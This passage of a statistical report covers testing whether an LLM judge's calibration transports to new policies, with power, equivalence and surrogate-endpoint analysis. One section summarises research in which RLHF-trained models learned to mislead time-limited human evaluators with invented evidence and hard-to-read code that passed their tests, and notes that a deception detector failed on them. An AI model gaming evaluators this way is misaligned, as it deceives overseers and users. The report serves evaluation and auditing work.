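The reverse does not hold, because the average prediction can be correct even when Prentice's criterion fails. The rule fitted to the forty phone calls predicts 0.65 at a score of 0.7 and 0.80 at a score of 0.9. Suppose half of the new assistant's replies score 0.7 and solve 75 per cent of problems, while the other half score 0.9 and solve 70 per cent. The residuals average +0.10 at the lower score and −0.10 at the higher one. The link has changed at both scores, so Prentice's criterion fails, but the average prediction and the true value are both 0.725. A company that only wants the assistant's overall success rate can safely use the rule, but one that sends every reply scoring below 0.8 to a human would be sending the replies that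 solve more problems.

Landesberg and Narayan see this as an advantage, because it replaces a condition that nobody can verify from scores with one that a few labels can contradict. They compare it to negative controls in epidemiology, variables known to have no causal connection with the treatment or the outcome. If one of them is associated with the treatment anyway, something is distorting the study.

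### The test with 100 labels

Suppose the company labels 100 replies and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is then 0.2/√100 = 0.02. The table shows the result for two possible mean residuals when four policies are tested at a threshold of 0.0125.

| Mean residual | t | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.31 | −15.5 | Below 0.001 | Fails |
| −0.03 | −1.5 | 0.14 | Passes |

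The policy would fail if its mean residual were more than about 0.05 from zero. A mean residual of −0.03 passes, but it doesn't show that the rule is exactly right, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.07 to +0.01.

The standard deviation of 0.2 is an assumption, but it is realistic for the Landesberg and Narayan benchmark. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalysed a small public sample from the benchmark that includes 480 labelled responses from the base policy. The oracle labels for those responses had a standard deviation of 0.227 and a correlation of 0.39 with the judge's scores. A straight-line rule fitted to data like these would leave residuals with a standard deviation of about 0.21.

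### Allowing for error in the calibration function

The simple t-test treats f as known, but the company learned it from a limited number of labels. Any error in f shifts many residuals in the same direction, so a larger audit sample doesn't average it out.

Landesberg and Narayan's remedy is to refit the rule several times, each time leaving out one part of the base policy's labels, and measure how much the mean residual moves. With five parts, the extra variance is 4/5 of the sum of squared deviations of the five results from their average. If the refits give mean residuals of −0.01, −0.02, −0.03, −0.04 and −0.05, the squared deviations add up to 0.001 and the extra variance is 0.0008. Adding the 0.0004 from the audit sample (0.02²) gives a total variance of 0.0012, which raises the standard error from 0.02 to about 0.035. The t statistic then shrinks from −1.5 to about −0.9 for a mean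 residual of −0.03, and from −15.5 to about −9 for one of −0.31.

The simple t-test is adequate for checking whether this particular rule gives the right average for the new assistant, because errors in the rule are part of what the company wants to catch. To test whether the link between score and outcome has changed, the company needs the wider standard error, or it will mistake a poorly fitted rule for a change in the link. In this example, a mean residual of −0.06 would fail the simple test (t = −3) but pass the test with the wider standard error (t = −1.7). A company that relies on the wider standard error should therefore report the assistant's value with an interval that also allows for error in f.

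That allowance can be large. When Landesberg and Narayan estimated policy values with a rule learned from 50 labels and applied to 1,000 responses, uncertainty about the rule made up about 90 per cent of the total variance. Across eight combinations of sample size and labelling rate, 95 per cent intervals that ignored this uncertainty contained the true value only 15 to 52 per cent of the time. Intervals that accounted for it by leaving out parts of the labels contained the true value 70 to 89 per cent of the time. These figures are for value estimates, not the transport test, but they suggest that a test widened in the same way may still raise too many false alarms. For estimating values, Landesberg and Narayan prefer to refit the rule on 2,000 random resamples of the data and correct for bias, which produced intervals that contained the true value about 95 per cent of the time.

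### The benchmark

Landesberg and Narayan drew 5,000 prompts at random from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models. Each prompt was the opening message of an English conversation. They removed 39 prompts with missing or unreliable data on the exact probability of each response under each policy, which other methods in the study needed. Five policies answered the remaining 4,961. GPT-4.1 nano served as the judge and GPT-5 as the oracle, and both rated each response from 0 to 100 for relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness. Landesberg and Narayan rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1.

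The transport test checked whether the rule learned on the base policy also held for the other four policies, with a quarter of the responses labelled and a threshold of 0.0125.

| Policy | Model | Instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Llama 3.3 70B | Be a helpful assistant | Used to learn the rule |
| Clone | Llama 3.3 70B, different random seed | Same as base | Passes |
| Premium | Llama 3.1 405B | Same as base | Passes |
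| Parallel universe | Llama 3.3 70B | Imagine many possible answers and give the one that most improves the user's life | Passes |
| Unhelpful | Llama 3.3 70B | Confuse and mislead the user | Fails: mean residual −0.31, p < 0.001 |

The residuals of the three passing policies were centred at zero. The clone was almost certain to pass because it is the base policy run a second time. Its result is a useful check against false alarms, but doesn't show whether the rule still holds when the policy changes. The evidence for that comes from the other two passing policies, one of which used a larger model and the other different instructions.

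The failure is large, but the judge's scores were enough to reject this policy without an audit. In the public sample, Sood compared the base and unhelpful policies on 20 prompts that both had answered. The judge scored the base policy's responses 0.54 higher on average, and higher in all 18 cases that were not ties. The test also showed that the calibrated estimate of the unhelpful policy's value was far too high.

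The unhelpful policy followed an instruction to be bad, and the benchmark contains no policy optimised against the judge. The result therefore shows that the test can detect a large error, but not how large an optimised policy's errors would be.

The oracle also limits the evidence. GPT-5 ran at a setting that makes its ratings vary at random, and Landesberg and Narayan did not score any response twice. This noise makes the test less sensitive but doesn't bias the mean residual. A fault that the judge and the oracle share is more serious, because it doesn't show up in the residual. Both are OpenAI models, so they may well share some faults.

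The documentation for *CJE* accordingly describes the benchmark as a "model-reference study, not human validation". It also reports a separate analysis that used physicians' grades for 29,511 judgements about medical answers. Two model judges were overconfident by 24.5 and 13 percentage points. After calibration on 5 per cent of the labels, the estimates came within 1.4 to 2.1 points of the result from all the labels. The analysis was a single run on existing data. It tested whether calibration works on one pool of answers, not whether a rule transports from one policy to another.

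### Rankings and levels

In this benchmark, calibration improved the estimates of the policies' values much more than it improved their ranking. Averaged over all settings, the judge's raw scores put 90.9 per cent of policy pairs in the right order, and calibration on score and response length raised this to 94.4 per cent.

Five policies form ten pairs. Four of these include the unhelpful policy, which is easy to place last. Another pair is the base policy and its clone, whose order is a matter of chance because they are the same system. That leaves only five pairs that compare different policies of similar quality.

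The estimated values improved far more. The typical error fell from 0.083 with raw scores to 0.022 after calibration on the score alone. The 95 per cent intervals around the raw averages never contained the true value in 50 repeated runs. Landesberg and Narayan point out that *Efficient inference for noisy LLM-as-a-judge evaluation* (2026), by a different group, also found that intervals built on biased judge scores never contained the true value. This supports their case for calibration but does not replicate the transport test.

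Sood's reanalysis uses the same responses and GPT-5 labels, and mainly aims to estimate how often one policy beats another, so it isn't a replication either. It does help explain why the raw values were so far off. For the base policy's responses, 61 per cent of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85, and the average score was 0.84, compared with an average label of 0.754. Subtracting the difference between these averages from every score would remove most of the error in the values without changing the ranking.

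These error and coverage figures all exclude the unhelpful policy, because it was designed to break the rule. They therefore describe the method's accuracy only for policies to which the rule transports. A team that skips the audit doesn't know whether the rule transports to its new policy.

### What the figure of 0.48 refers to

One statement in the paper is hard to reconcile with the rest. Landesberg and Narayan argue that the bias of −0.31 doesn't change the unhelpful policy's place in the ranking, because its "corrected value" of about 0.48 is still well below the other policies' values of about 0.75.

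A corrected value is the prediction plus the mean residual, which is −0.31 here. If 0.48 is the corrected value, the prediction was 0.48 + 0.31 = 0.79. The rule would have ranked the unhelpful policy above policies worth about 0.75, and the correction would have reversed that order. If 0.48 is the uncorrected prediction, the true value is about 0.17 and the unhelpful policy comes last with or without the correction, as the argument requires.

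The reported share of correctly ordered pairs is above 90 per cent, which supports the second reading. A prediction of 0.79 could reverse all four pairs that include the unhelpful policy, leaving at most 60 per cent of pairs in the correct order.

The public sample supports the same conclusion. On the 20 matched prompts in Sood's analysis, the base policy's oracle score was on average 0.645 higher than the unhelpful policy's. No label can exceed 1, so the unhelpful policy's true mean on those prompts was at most 0.355. If the base policy did about as well on them as on the rest of the sample, the unhelpful policy's mean was nearer 0.11. Twenty prompts are too few to establish the value for the full benchmark, but a true value of 0.48 would be surprising. The published number is probably the prediction, mislabelled as the corrected value.

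On this reading, calibration made the estimate for the unhelpful policy worse. The judge's raw scores for that policy averaged roughly 0.3 in the public sample, about 0.13 above the true value of 0.17, while the calibrated prediction was 0.31 too high. This is likely because the base policy seldom writes bad responses, so the low end of the calibration rule was fitted to a few weak but honest attempts and then applied to responses written to mislead.

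### A worse policy can fail even if the judge is no less accurate

A failed test shows that the level claim is wrong, but it doesn't show that the policy has deceived the judge. The link between score and outcome also depends on how good the policy's responses are overall.

Suppose the judge that passes 90 per cent of good replies and 20 per cent of bad ones always keeps these rates. Under the old assistant, 70 per cent of replies are good. By Bayes' rule, 91 per cent of the replies that pass are then good, and 23 per cent of those that don't pass are good. The calibration function learns these two numbers.

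| Share of replies that are good | Share that pass | Predicted share of good replies | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 48% | 56% | −0.16 |
| 70% (old assistant) | 69% | 70% | 0 |
| 90% | 83% | 80% | +0.10 |

The predictions stay too close to the old assistant's 70 per cent, so they are too high for a much worse assistant and too low for a much better one. Both assistants fail the test, the worse one with a negative mean residual and the better one with a positive one, even though the judge treats good and bad replies exactly as before. The less accurate the judge, the closer the predictions stay to the old average.

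Landesberg and Narayan observed this effect in a separate experiment with 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers, where the outcome was which answer people preferred. The first answer won about 51 per cent of the test pairs. Their estimate was 0.14 too low when they learned the rule from a sample in which the first answer won 30 per cent of pairs, and 0.14 too high when it won 70 per cent.

They compared this with the Rogan–Gladen method, which medical statisticians use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It measures how often the judge passes good replies and how often it rejects bad ones, and works backwards from the pass rate:

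share of good replies = (pass rate + share of bad replies rejected − 1) / J,

where J is the share of good replies passed plus the share of bad replies rejected, minus 1. For the weaker assistant in the table, this gives (0.48 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70 = 0.40, which is correct. In the experiment, its average bias stayed below 0.007 however Landesberg and Narayan changed the mix of the calibration sample. When the calibration and test samples had the same mix, though, its typical error was 0.032, against 0.009 for the calibration function. It also requires the judge's error rates to stay the same, which they would not if a new policy wrote more persuasive bad replies.

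The unhelpful policy was far worse than the base policy, so this effect alone would give it a negative mean residual. It isn't known how much of the −0.31 comes from this effect and how much comes from responses that are worse than the base policy's at the same score.

### A model that judges its own code

Landesberg and Narayan also ran the test in their programming experiment, which used 257 problems from the public MBPP collection. Unit tests served as the oracle, so the evidence doesn't depend on a model's assessment of what is good. The judge, GPT-4o mini, estimated the probability that each solution would pass. The base policy was the larger GPT-4o, and one of the other policies was GPT-4o mini itself, so in that case the judge was rating its own solutions.

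That policy failed the test with a mean residual of −0.065 (p = 0.006). A policy that wrote deliberately buggy code also failed. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the first failure to the judge's preference for its own output. They advise teams never to use a model to judge itself without running the transport test.

The advice is sensible, but the result has a simpler explanation. Suppose the calibration function had not used the judge's scores and had predicted the base policy's pass rate of 87.4 per cent for every solution.

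| Policy | Share passing unit tests | Mean residual if every prediction is 87.4% | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with expert instructions | 87.2% | −0.002 | Passes |
| GPT-4o with minimal instructions | 87.4% | 0 | Passes |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.9% | −0.065 | Fails, −0.065 |
| Deliberately buggy | 56.0% | −0.314 | Fails, −0.280 |

The constant prediction reproduces the self-judging result to three decimal places and comes close on the buggy policy. A judge that can barely tell correct code from incorrect code would produce this pattern for any weaker model, even if it showed no favouritism. Landesberg and Narayan report that J, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one, was only 0.05 on code correctness.

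Self-preference may still have played a part, since a judge that favoured its own solutions could also have hidden the difference in quality. The experiment had only one judge, so it can't separate the two explanations. Scores for the same solutions from a second judge, of similar accuracy but from a different developer, could separate them. If the mean residual stayed at about −0.065, self-preference would not be the cause.

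The table also shows that the two passes are weak evidence. Both policies solved almost exactly as many problems as the base policy, so even a rule that did not use the judge would have passed. In the main benchmark, the judge was more informative but still gave most of the base policy's responses the same score. The passes there may also be partly due to the policies' similar quality.

### Refusing to state a level

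When a policy fails the test, Landesberg and Narayan recommend flagging its estimated value as biased and reporting the size and direction of the error. The team can then learn a new rule from the policy's own labels or evaluate the policy with oracle labels alone. If it does neither, it should make no claim about that policy's absolute value. The team can still use rankings among the policies that passed.

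The paper's text and algorithm differ on what triggers this refusal. In the results section, Landesberg and Narayan write that the unhelpful policy's failure automatically triggers REFUSE-LEVEL, a block on level claims. But the algorithm sets that block only when too many of the new policy's scores lie outside the labelled range and the rule is flat at the edge. Neither the algorithm nor the accompanying table of default checks includes the mean residual.

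A team that implemented the algorithm as printed could therefore publish a value 0.31 too high if the policy's scores stayed within the range seen before. A policy optimised to earn ordinary high scores would easily meet that condition.

The documentation for *CJE* describes the REFUSE-LEVEL warning and the transport test as separate checks. The warning depends on the range of the scores, while the transport test is an optional audit for which the user must supply labels. The audit can pass, fail or be inconclusive. Until someone runs it, the software marks transport as not checked and attaches the words "borrowed calibration" to the estimate.

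An invented example in the documentation shows why that label matters. A production system and a candidate replacement each answer the same 20 prompts, and human raters label ten of the production system's responses but none of the candidate's. The software estimates the production system's value at 0.786 (95 per cent interval 0.696 to 0.876) and the candidate's at 0.824 (0.766 to 0.882).

The candidate has no labels, yet it gets the narrower interval. That interval accounts for the small number of prompts and for error in fitting the rule, but not for the rule being wrong for the candidate's responses. A shift of 0.038 in the calibration would erase the candidate's apparent lead. The documentation recommends labelling at least 20 random responses from the candidate, which would remove the need to use the production system's rule.

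## What a passed test can miss

A policy passes the transport test when the labelled sample gives too little evidence that its mean residual differs from zero. The calibration function may be right on average for that policy. But the sample may also have been too small to reveal the error, overestimates may have cancelled underestimates, or the sample may not have included the worst replies. The team may also have tried so many candidates that one passed by luck. If the oracle labels share the judge's mistakes, collecting more labels won't reveal the problem.

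### Small samples

The power of a test is its chance of detecting an error of a given size. If the residuals have standard deviation σ and the team has m labels, the bias that the test detects 80 per cent of the time is about

(2.50 + 0.84) · σ/√m.

At the benchmark's threshold of 0.0125, a policy fails when its mean residual is more than 2.50 standard errors from zero. A policy with a true bias of exactly that size would fail only half the time. The bias would have to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 3.34 in total, for the policy to fail four times in five. The table assumes σ = 0.2, as in the earlier example.

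| Labels | Bias detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a bias of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.094 | 23% |
| 100 | 0.067 | 50% |
| 200 | 0.047 | 85% |
| 500 | 0.030 | Over 99% |
| 1,115 | 0.020 | Over 99% |

Landesberg and Narayan recommend at least 50 labels for the audit. With 50, an assistant whose success rate the rule overstates by five percentage points still passes about three times in four. The audit is coarse compared with the rest of their method, whose default thresholds they set for evaluations of about 5,000 prompts that can detect differences of 0.02 between policies. A team could report that one assistant beats another by 0.02 after an audit that would probably have missed a bias of 0.04.

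The passes in the benchmark are stronger evidence than a pass on 50 labels. A quarter of the responses were labelled. If that quarter was drawn from all 4,961 prompts, each policy had about 1,240 labels, enough to detect a bias of 0.019.

Yes-or-no outcomes need far more labels than graded ratings. A residual standard deviation of 0.2 is realistic for graded ratings, but for phone calls the support company records only whether the problem is solved. With a success rate around 70 per cent and a judge that predicts individual outcomes poorly, the residuals would have a standard deviation of about 0.45. The company could then detect a bias of 0.11 with 200 calls, but would need about 5,600 to detect a bias of 0.02.

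Error in the calibration function limits how small a change in the link the test can detect, and more audit labels don't reduce that error. In the earlier example, it added 0.0008 to the variance of the mean residual. A company that uses the wider standard error therefore can't reliably detect a change smaller than about 0.094, even with unlimited audit labels. To detect smaller changes, it has to label more of the base policy's replies.

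The remedy is to decide, before drawing the sample, how large a bias would matter, and to calculate how many labels are needed to detect it. A better judge, or a useful second input such as response length, reduces that number by making the residuals smaller. Halving their standard deviation cuts it to a quarter.

### Showing that the bias is small

A team that collects few labels is likely to pass the test whether or not transport holds, so a pass doesn't prove transport. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about comparisons of translation systems, where a non-significant result can't establish that two conditions are equivalent.

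An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by requiring evidence that the bias is small. The team chooses a margin δ, the largest bias it can tolerate. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which uses two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the bias is −δ or lower, the other tests the hypothesis that it is +δ or higher, and the policy passes only if the team rejects both. At the 5 per cent level, this is the same as checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval for the mean residual lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

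The earlier sample of 100 labels, with a mean residual of −0.03 and a standard error of 0.02, passed the ordinary test. It fails an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05 because its 90 per cent interval, from −0.063 to +0.003, extends below −0.05. Conversely, a policy with 5,000 labels and a mean residual of −0.01 fails the ordinary test, even though its interval, from about −0.015 to −0.005, is well within the margin.

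If the true bias is zero, the number of labels needed for an 80 per cent chance of passing is

m = (1.645 + 1.282)² · σ²/δ².

With σ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, this gives 137 labels. With only 50 labels, even a policy with no bias would pass less than one time in ten. If the true bias is 0.02, which is still within the margin, the company needs about 275 labels because the bias is closer to the margin. A margin of 0.02 would require about 860 labels even with no bias. These figures treat the calibration function as fixed.

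The choice of margin strongly affects the result. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares listeners' ratings of a small trained model and GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale, with a margin of 0.25. The 90 per cent interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229. The whole interval is above zero, which suggests a small real difference. It is also within the margin, so the two models count as equivalent, though they would not with a margin of 0.2.

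Researchers therefore need to set the margin before they see the data, and they justify their choice in different ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this is about a fifth of a standard deviation of the scores. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 percentage points because the gap between the groups of models it compares is 30 to 48 points. It also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points. For a level claim, it is better to base the margin on the decision at stake. If the company will launch its assistant only above a success rate of 70 per cent and the predicted rate is 74 per cent, a bias of 0.04 could reverse the decision. The margin should then be no more than 0.04, and testing against a margin of that size takes about 214 labels.

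### Errors that cancel

Suppose every reply from a new assistant has a 60 per cent chance of solving the problem. The calibration function predicts 80 per cent for half of the replies and 40 per cent for the rest. It is 20 percentage points too high for the first half and 20 too low for the second, so the mean residual is zero. The assistant passes the transport test, and with enough labels it also passes the equivalence test, even though the scores don't help identify which of its replies are good.

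This matters once the company uses the scores to choose between replies. If it generates two drafts per message and sends the one with the higher score, it sends an overrated reply three times in four. The average predicted success rate rises to 70 per cent, while the true rate stays at 60.

Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals by score decile. The company sorts the audit sample by score, divides it into ten equal groups and tests the mean residual in each. With 200 labels, each group has 20 and a standard error of about 0.045. An error of 0.2 would usually show up, even at the stricter threshold of 0.005 that ten tests require. To detect a bias of 0.05 in any one decile, the company would need about 213 labels in that decile, or more than 2,000 in all. With a small audit, splitting the sample into two or three groups makes more sense, because five labels per decile would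 show almost nothing.

Checking the mean residual in each score decile won't detect errors that cancel at every score. If the rule overrates long replies by 0.2 and underrates short ones by 0.2, whatever their score, and the assistant writes equal numbers of each, every decile has a mean residual near zero. Splitting the sample by length reveals the problem, because with 100 labels in each group an error of 0.2 is ten standard errors from zero.

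A split like this also shows how long a pass is likely to last. If customers start asking more complicated questions and the share of long replies rises from 50 to 70 per cent, the mean residual becomes 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.2 = −0.08. The average prediction is then eight points too high, even though the assistant, the judge and the errors for each kind of reply haven't changed.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend separate tests for subgroups of users when fairness is a concern, but a random audit sample rarely includes enough labels from each subgroup. If 5 per cent of customers write in a second language, a sample of 200 labels includes about ten of theirs, which is enough to reliably detect only a bias of about 0.2. To detect a bias of 0.05, the company would have to label about 180 conversations from that group. It also has to identify the right groups to test. A policy that has learned to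 exploit a feature of replies that nobody recorded could pass every check on the list.

### Rare failures

If a flaw affects 1 per cent of replies, a random sample of 100 will contain no flawed replies about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a sample of 50 will contain none about 61 per cent of the time. The company needs to label 299 replies to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one flawed reply. A sample of 100 with no flawed replies is compatible with a true rate as high as 3 per cent.

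The test can pass even when the sample includes flawed replies. Suppose one reply in 100 falsely tells the customer that a technician has fixed everything, and each such reply has a residual of −0.8. The mean residual is then −0.008, and the test would need about 7,000 labels to detect it reliably. This hardly matters for the level claim, since the prediction is wrong by less than one percentage point. But the company may care more about the customers who were told something false than about the average. It should therefore read the replies with the largest negative residuals as well as checking the mean, because a reader can notice the flaw from a single example.

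The company can find such replies with fewer labels if it knows where to look. When a policy has been selected or trained to score highly, an obvious place is among the highest-scoring replies. Suppose the assistant has written 10,000 replies, and all 100 flawed ones are among the 1,000 with the highest scores. The company uses half of its 100 labels on that top tenth.

| | Top tenth by score | Other replies |
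|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Labels | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that a reply is chosen | 1 in 20 | 1 in 180 |
| Weight of each label | 20 | 180 |
| Mean residual | −0.08 | 0 |

One in ten of the top replies is flawed, so the chance of missing every flawed one falls from 37 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. The company should expect to find about five of them.

The sample no longer represents the assistant's replies, though, and its plain average is misleading. The average of the 100 residuals would be about −0.04, five times the true figure. To correct for this, the company divides each residual by the probability eᵢ with which it chose that reply, adds up the results and divides by the total number of replies N:

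estimated mean residual = (1/N) · Σ εᵢ/eᵢ.

Here the top group contributes 50 × 20 × (−0.08) = −80 and the others contribute nothing, so the estimate is −80/10,000 = −0.008, which is correct. Landesberg and Narayan give the general version of this correction for teams that label some prompts more often than others. The correction works only if every reply had some chance of being selected and that chance depended on recorded information, such as the prompt or the score, and not on the outcome. A reply that an engineer added because it looked suspicious has no known probability of selection, so it can't go into the average, although it may still be worth reading.

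If the residuals are equally spread out in both groups, oversampling gives the weighted mean a standard error of about 0.026 instead of 0.02, the same as a simple random sample of 61 labels would give. And if the flawed replies have ordinary scores after all, oversampling raises the chance of missing them from 37 to 57 per cent, because only 50 labels cover that part of the range. A company that doesn't know which scores flawed replies are likely to have is therefore better off with a random sample.

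### Trying candidates until one passes

Suppose the company tests ten new versions of its assistant with 200 labels each, and the calibration function overrates all ten by 0.05. Each version has a 15 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 80 per cent. The company will launch the version that passes, although the calibration function overrates it as much as the others and it passed only because of a lucky sample of labels.

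The Bonferroni correction makes this worse by lowering the threshold for each of the ten tests to 0.005. An overrated version then passes 23 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one of the ten passes rises to 93 per cent.

With equivalence tests, the correction helps the company because it limits the chance of approving a biased policy. Testing each of the ten versions at the 0.005 level keeps the chance of approving any version with a bias of 0.05 or more to at most 5 per cent. A version with no bias then needs about 238 labels for an 80 per cent chance of passing, compared with 137 when there is only one candidate.

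Landesberg and Narayan warn about a related effect, the winner's curse. When a team scans many policies, the highest estimate is probably too high because of luck. They recommend a correction such as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for comparisons among more than five policies, and advise teams to specify the important comparisons in advance. They leave methods that account fully for selection among many policies to future work.

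A simpler safeguard is to choose a version first and then audit it again with fresh labels. The earlier luck doesn't carry over, so an overrated version again has only a 15 per cent chance of passing with 200 labels. The messages have to be new as well. If the engineers read the failures from the first audit and rewrite the assistant's instructions to fix those cases, the new version may do well on the same 200 messages and no better on any others. The company also can't test a refitted calibration function on the labels it used for the refit.

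Labels often arrive a few at a time, which gives a team another way to repeat a test until it passes. With the ordinary test, the first pass can come almost immediately, because 20 labels give only about an 8 per cent chance of detecting a bias of 0.05. An equivalence test prevents such an early pass, but a biased policy still gets several chances to pass if the team checks after every batch and stops when the interval first fits inside the margin.

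Sequential tests correct for these repeated looks. In the crudest version, the team fixes the number of looks in advance and divides the error rate among them, so five looks at the 1 per cent level keep the total at 5 per cent or less. A more flexible version uses a confidence sequence, an interval that the team recalculates after each label and that has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever excluding the true value. The team can then stop at any point, but the interval has to be wider. For normally distributed residuals with a standard deviation of 0.2, one standard construction gives about ±0.043 after 200 labels, compared with ±0.028 for an ordinary 95 per cent interval.

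### Labels that share the judge's mistake

Every remedy so far relies on more labels or a better use of them. None of them helps if the labels are wrong. Write Y* for the outcome that the company really cares about. Landesberg and Narayan's assumption that the oracle label agrees with it on average is then

E[Y* | X, A] = E[Y | X, A].

Without this assumption, the error in a level claim has two parts. With E′ again for an average over the new policy's responses,

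E′[Y*] − E′[f(S, X)] = E′[Y* − Y] + E′[Y − f(S, X)].

The transport test measures only the second part. Suppose a very reassuring assistant persuades some customers that their problems are solved when they aren't. The calibration function predicts a success rate of 72 per cent, and 72 per cent of customers say on the phone that the problem is gone, so the mean residual is zero. But 12 per cent of all customers are wrong to say so, which makes the true success rate 60 per cent. A larger audit would only make the company more confident in the incorrect 72 per cent figure.

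This is a particular danger after optimisation, because whatever persuades the judge may also persuade the people or models that provide the labels. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human evaluators. It distinguished whether an answer was correct (in this report's terms, the ideal outcome), whether people with limited time approved it (the oracle label), and the reward used in training (the surrogate score).

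The researchers trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. For question answering, they used two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's evaluations of answers to similar questions. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest unit tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Then 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers was right, with the passage in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Evaluators earned more when they were right.

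| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate before training | Evaluators' error rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training with the task-specific reward, evaluators accepted 41.0 per cent of the wrong answers before training and 65.1 per cent after. Evaluators also became more confident in these mistaken judgements, so keeping only the labels they felt sure about would not have solved the problem. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

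A judge and an oracle can come to share a mistake, as the programming task shows. The training reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49. By the usual standard of agreement with humans, the training reward was therefore a better measure than actual correctness. Wen and colleagues did not run a transport test, but if a judge had accurately predicted the evaluators' approval after training, the policy would have passed.

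Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question-answering model received only the first 482 tokens of passages that average about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. In a rerun of the original set-up, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time.

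Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-reward experiment with a newer model, the full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had slipped from about 52 to 50. They attribute the original decline entirely to the missing information, but their follow-up doesn't quite support this. When they used the newer model with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The full passages explain the large gain in accuracy, but something else about the new set-up must have helped stop the reward hacking.

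Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the experiment with the task-specific reward. They also acknowledge not testing how much it mattered that the programming code cut off the problem description in roughly 30 per cent of cases. Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, since real evaluators can't check everything either. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper doesn't mention this choice.

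The critique greatly weakens the 2024 study as evidence about how often standard training produces misleading models. It matters less for an audit, because the evaluators had the passages and still accepted more wrong answers after training. A faulty training pipeline may have produced those answers, but a company can have a faulty pipeline without knowing it, and would then rely on labels from people who had been misled. The same problem arose more recently with labels from a model, when invented policies deceived Liu and colleagues' gold judge.

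Tools for detecting deception inside a model have not replaced better labels. One detector, which uses a model's internal activity, had identified deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues tried it on their trained models.

The direct remedy is to check some of the labels against a slower, more reliable measurement. For the question-answering task, that measurement was the verdict of three to five people with no time limit. The support company could check account records a month after the call to see whether the problem had returned. If customers overstate the success rate by 12 percentage points, rechecking about 60 randomly chosen calls gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the overstatement at the 5 per cent significance level. The second measurement has to fail in different ways from the first. Phoning the same customers again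 the next day would probably produce the same polite answers.

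## Testing whether changes in the score predict changes in the outcome

The transport test needs fresh labels for every new policy, and its result applies only to that policy. A company that revises its assistant every week may want broader evidence that when a change raises the judge's score, the share of problems solved usually rises too. This evidence can come only from past changes, such as prompt edits and model swaps. Each change is one data point, consisting of its effect on the score and its effect on the outcome. Medical statisticians call the link between these two effects trial-level surrogacy, because their data points are clinical trials.

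### Patients and trials

In *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) separately measured whether patients who do better on a surrogate also do better on the outcome, and whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. Each measure is an R², the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for.

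Buyse and Molenberghs had earlier proposed dividing a treatment's effect on the outcome by its effect on the surrogate in a single trial, then applying that ratio to the next treatment. The ratio was 0.60 in data on ovarian cancer. But a line through the origin can always fit one point perfectly, so a single trial can't show how much the ratio varies.

The ovarian data came from four trials with 1,194 patients. Four trials gave too few data points, so the statisticians treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate unit, which gave them 50 units. They used the time until the cancer progressed as the surrogate for survival. R² was 0.94 across units and 0.89 across patients, and they judged the surrogate good enough to use. But all four trials compared the same two drug combinations, so the result shows that the relationship held across hospitals but doesn't show whether it holds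 across different kinds of treatment.

A score can predict the outcome for individual patients even when a treatment's effect on the score doesn't predict its effect on the outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients who had drug treatment before surgery. Patients with no tumour left after the drugs had less than half the rate of later relapse or death (hazard ratio 0.44). Across the trials, though, a drug's effect on the share of patients with no tumour left was almost useless for predicting its effect on relapse and death (R² = 0.03).

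One explanation is that patients with less dangerous cancers do well on both measures whatever the drug does. Another is that doctors who find remaining tumour may treat the patient more aggressively, which makes up for the weaker drug. A support company that passes low-scoring replies to a human agent would weaken the relationship between score and outcome in the same way.

### Either kind of surrogacy can hold without the other

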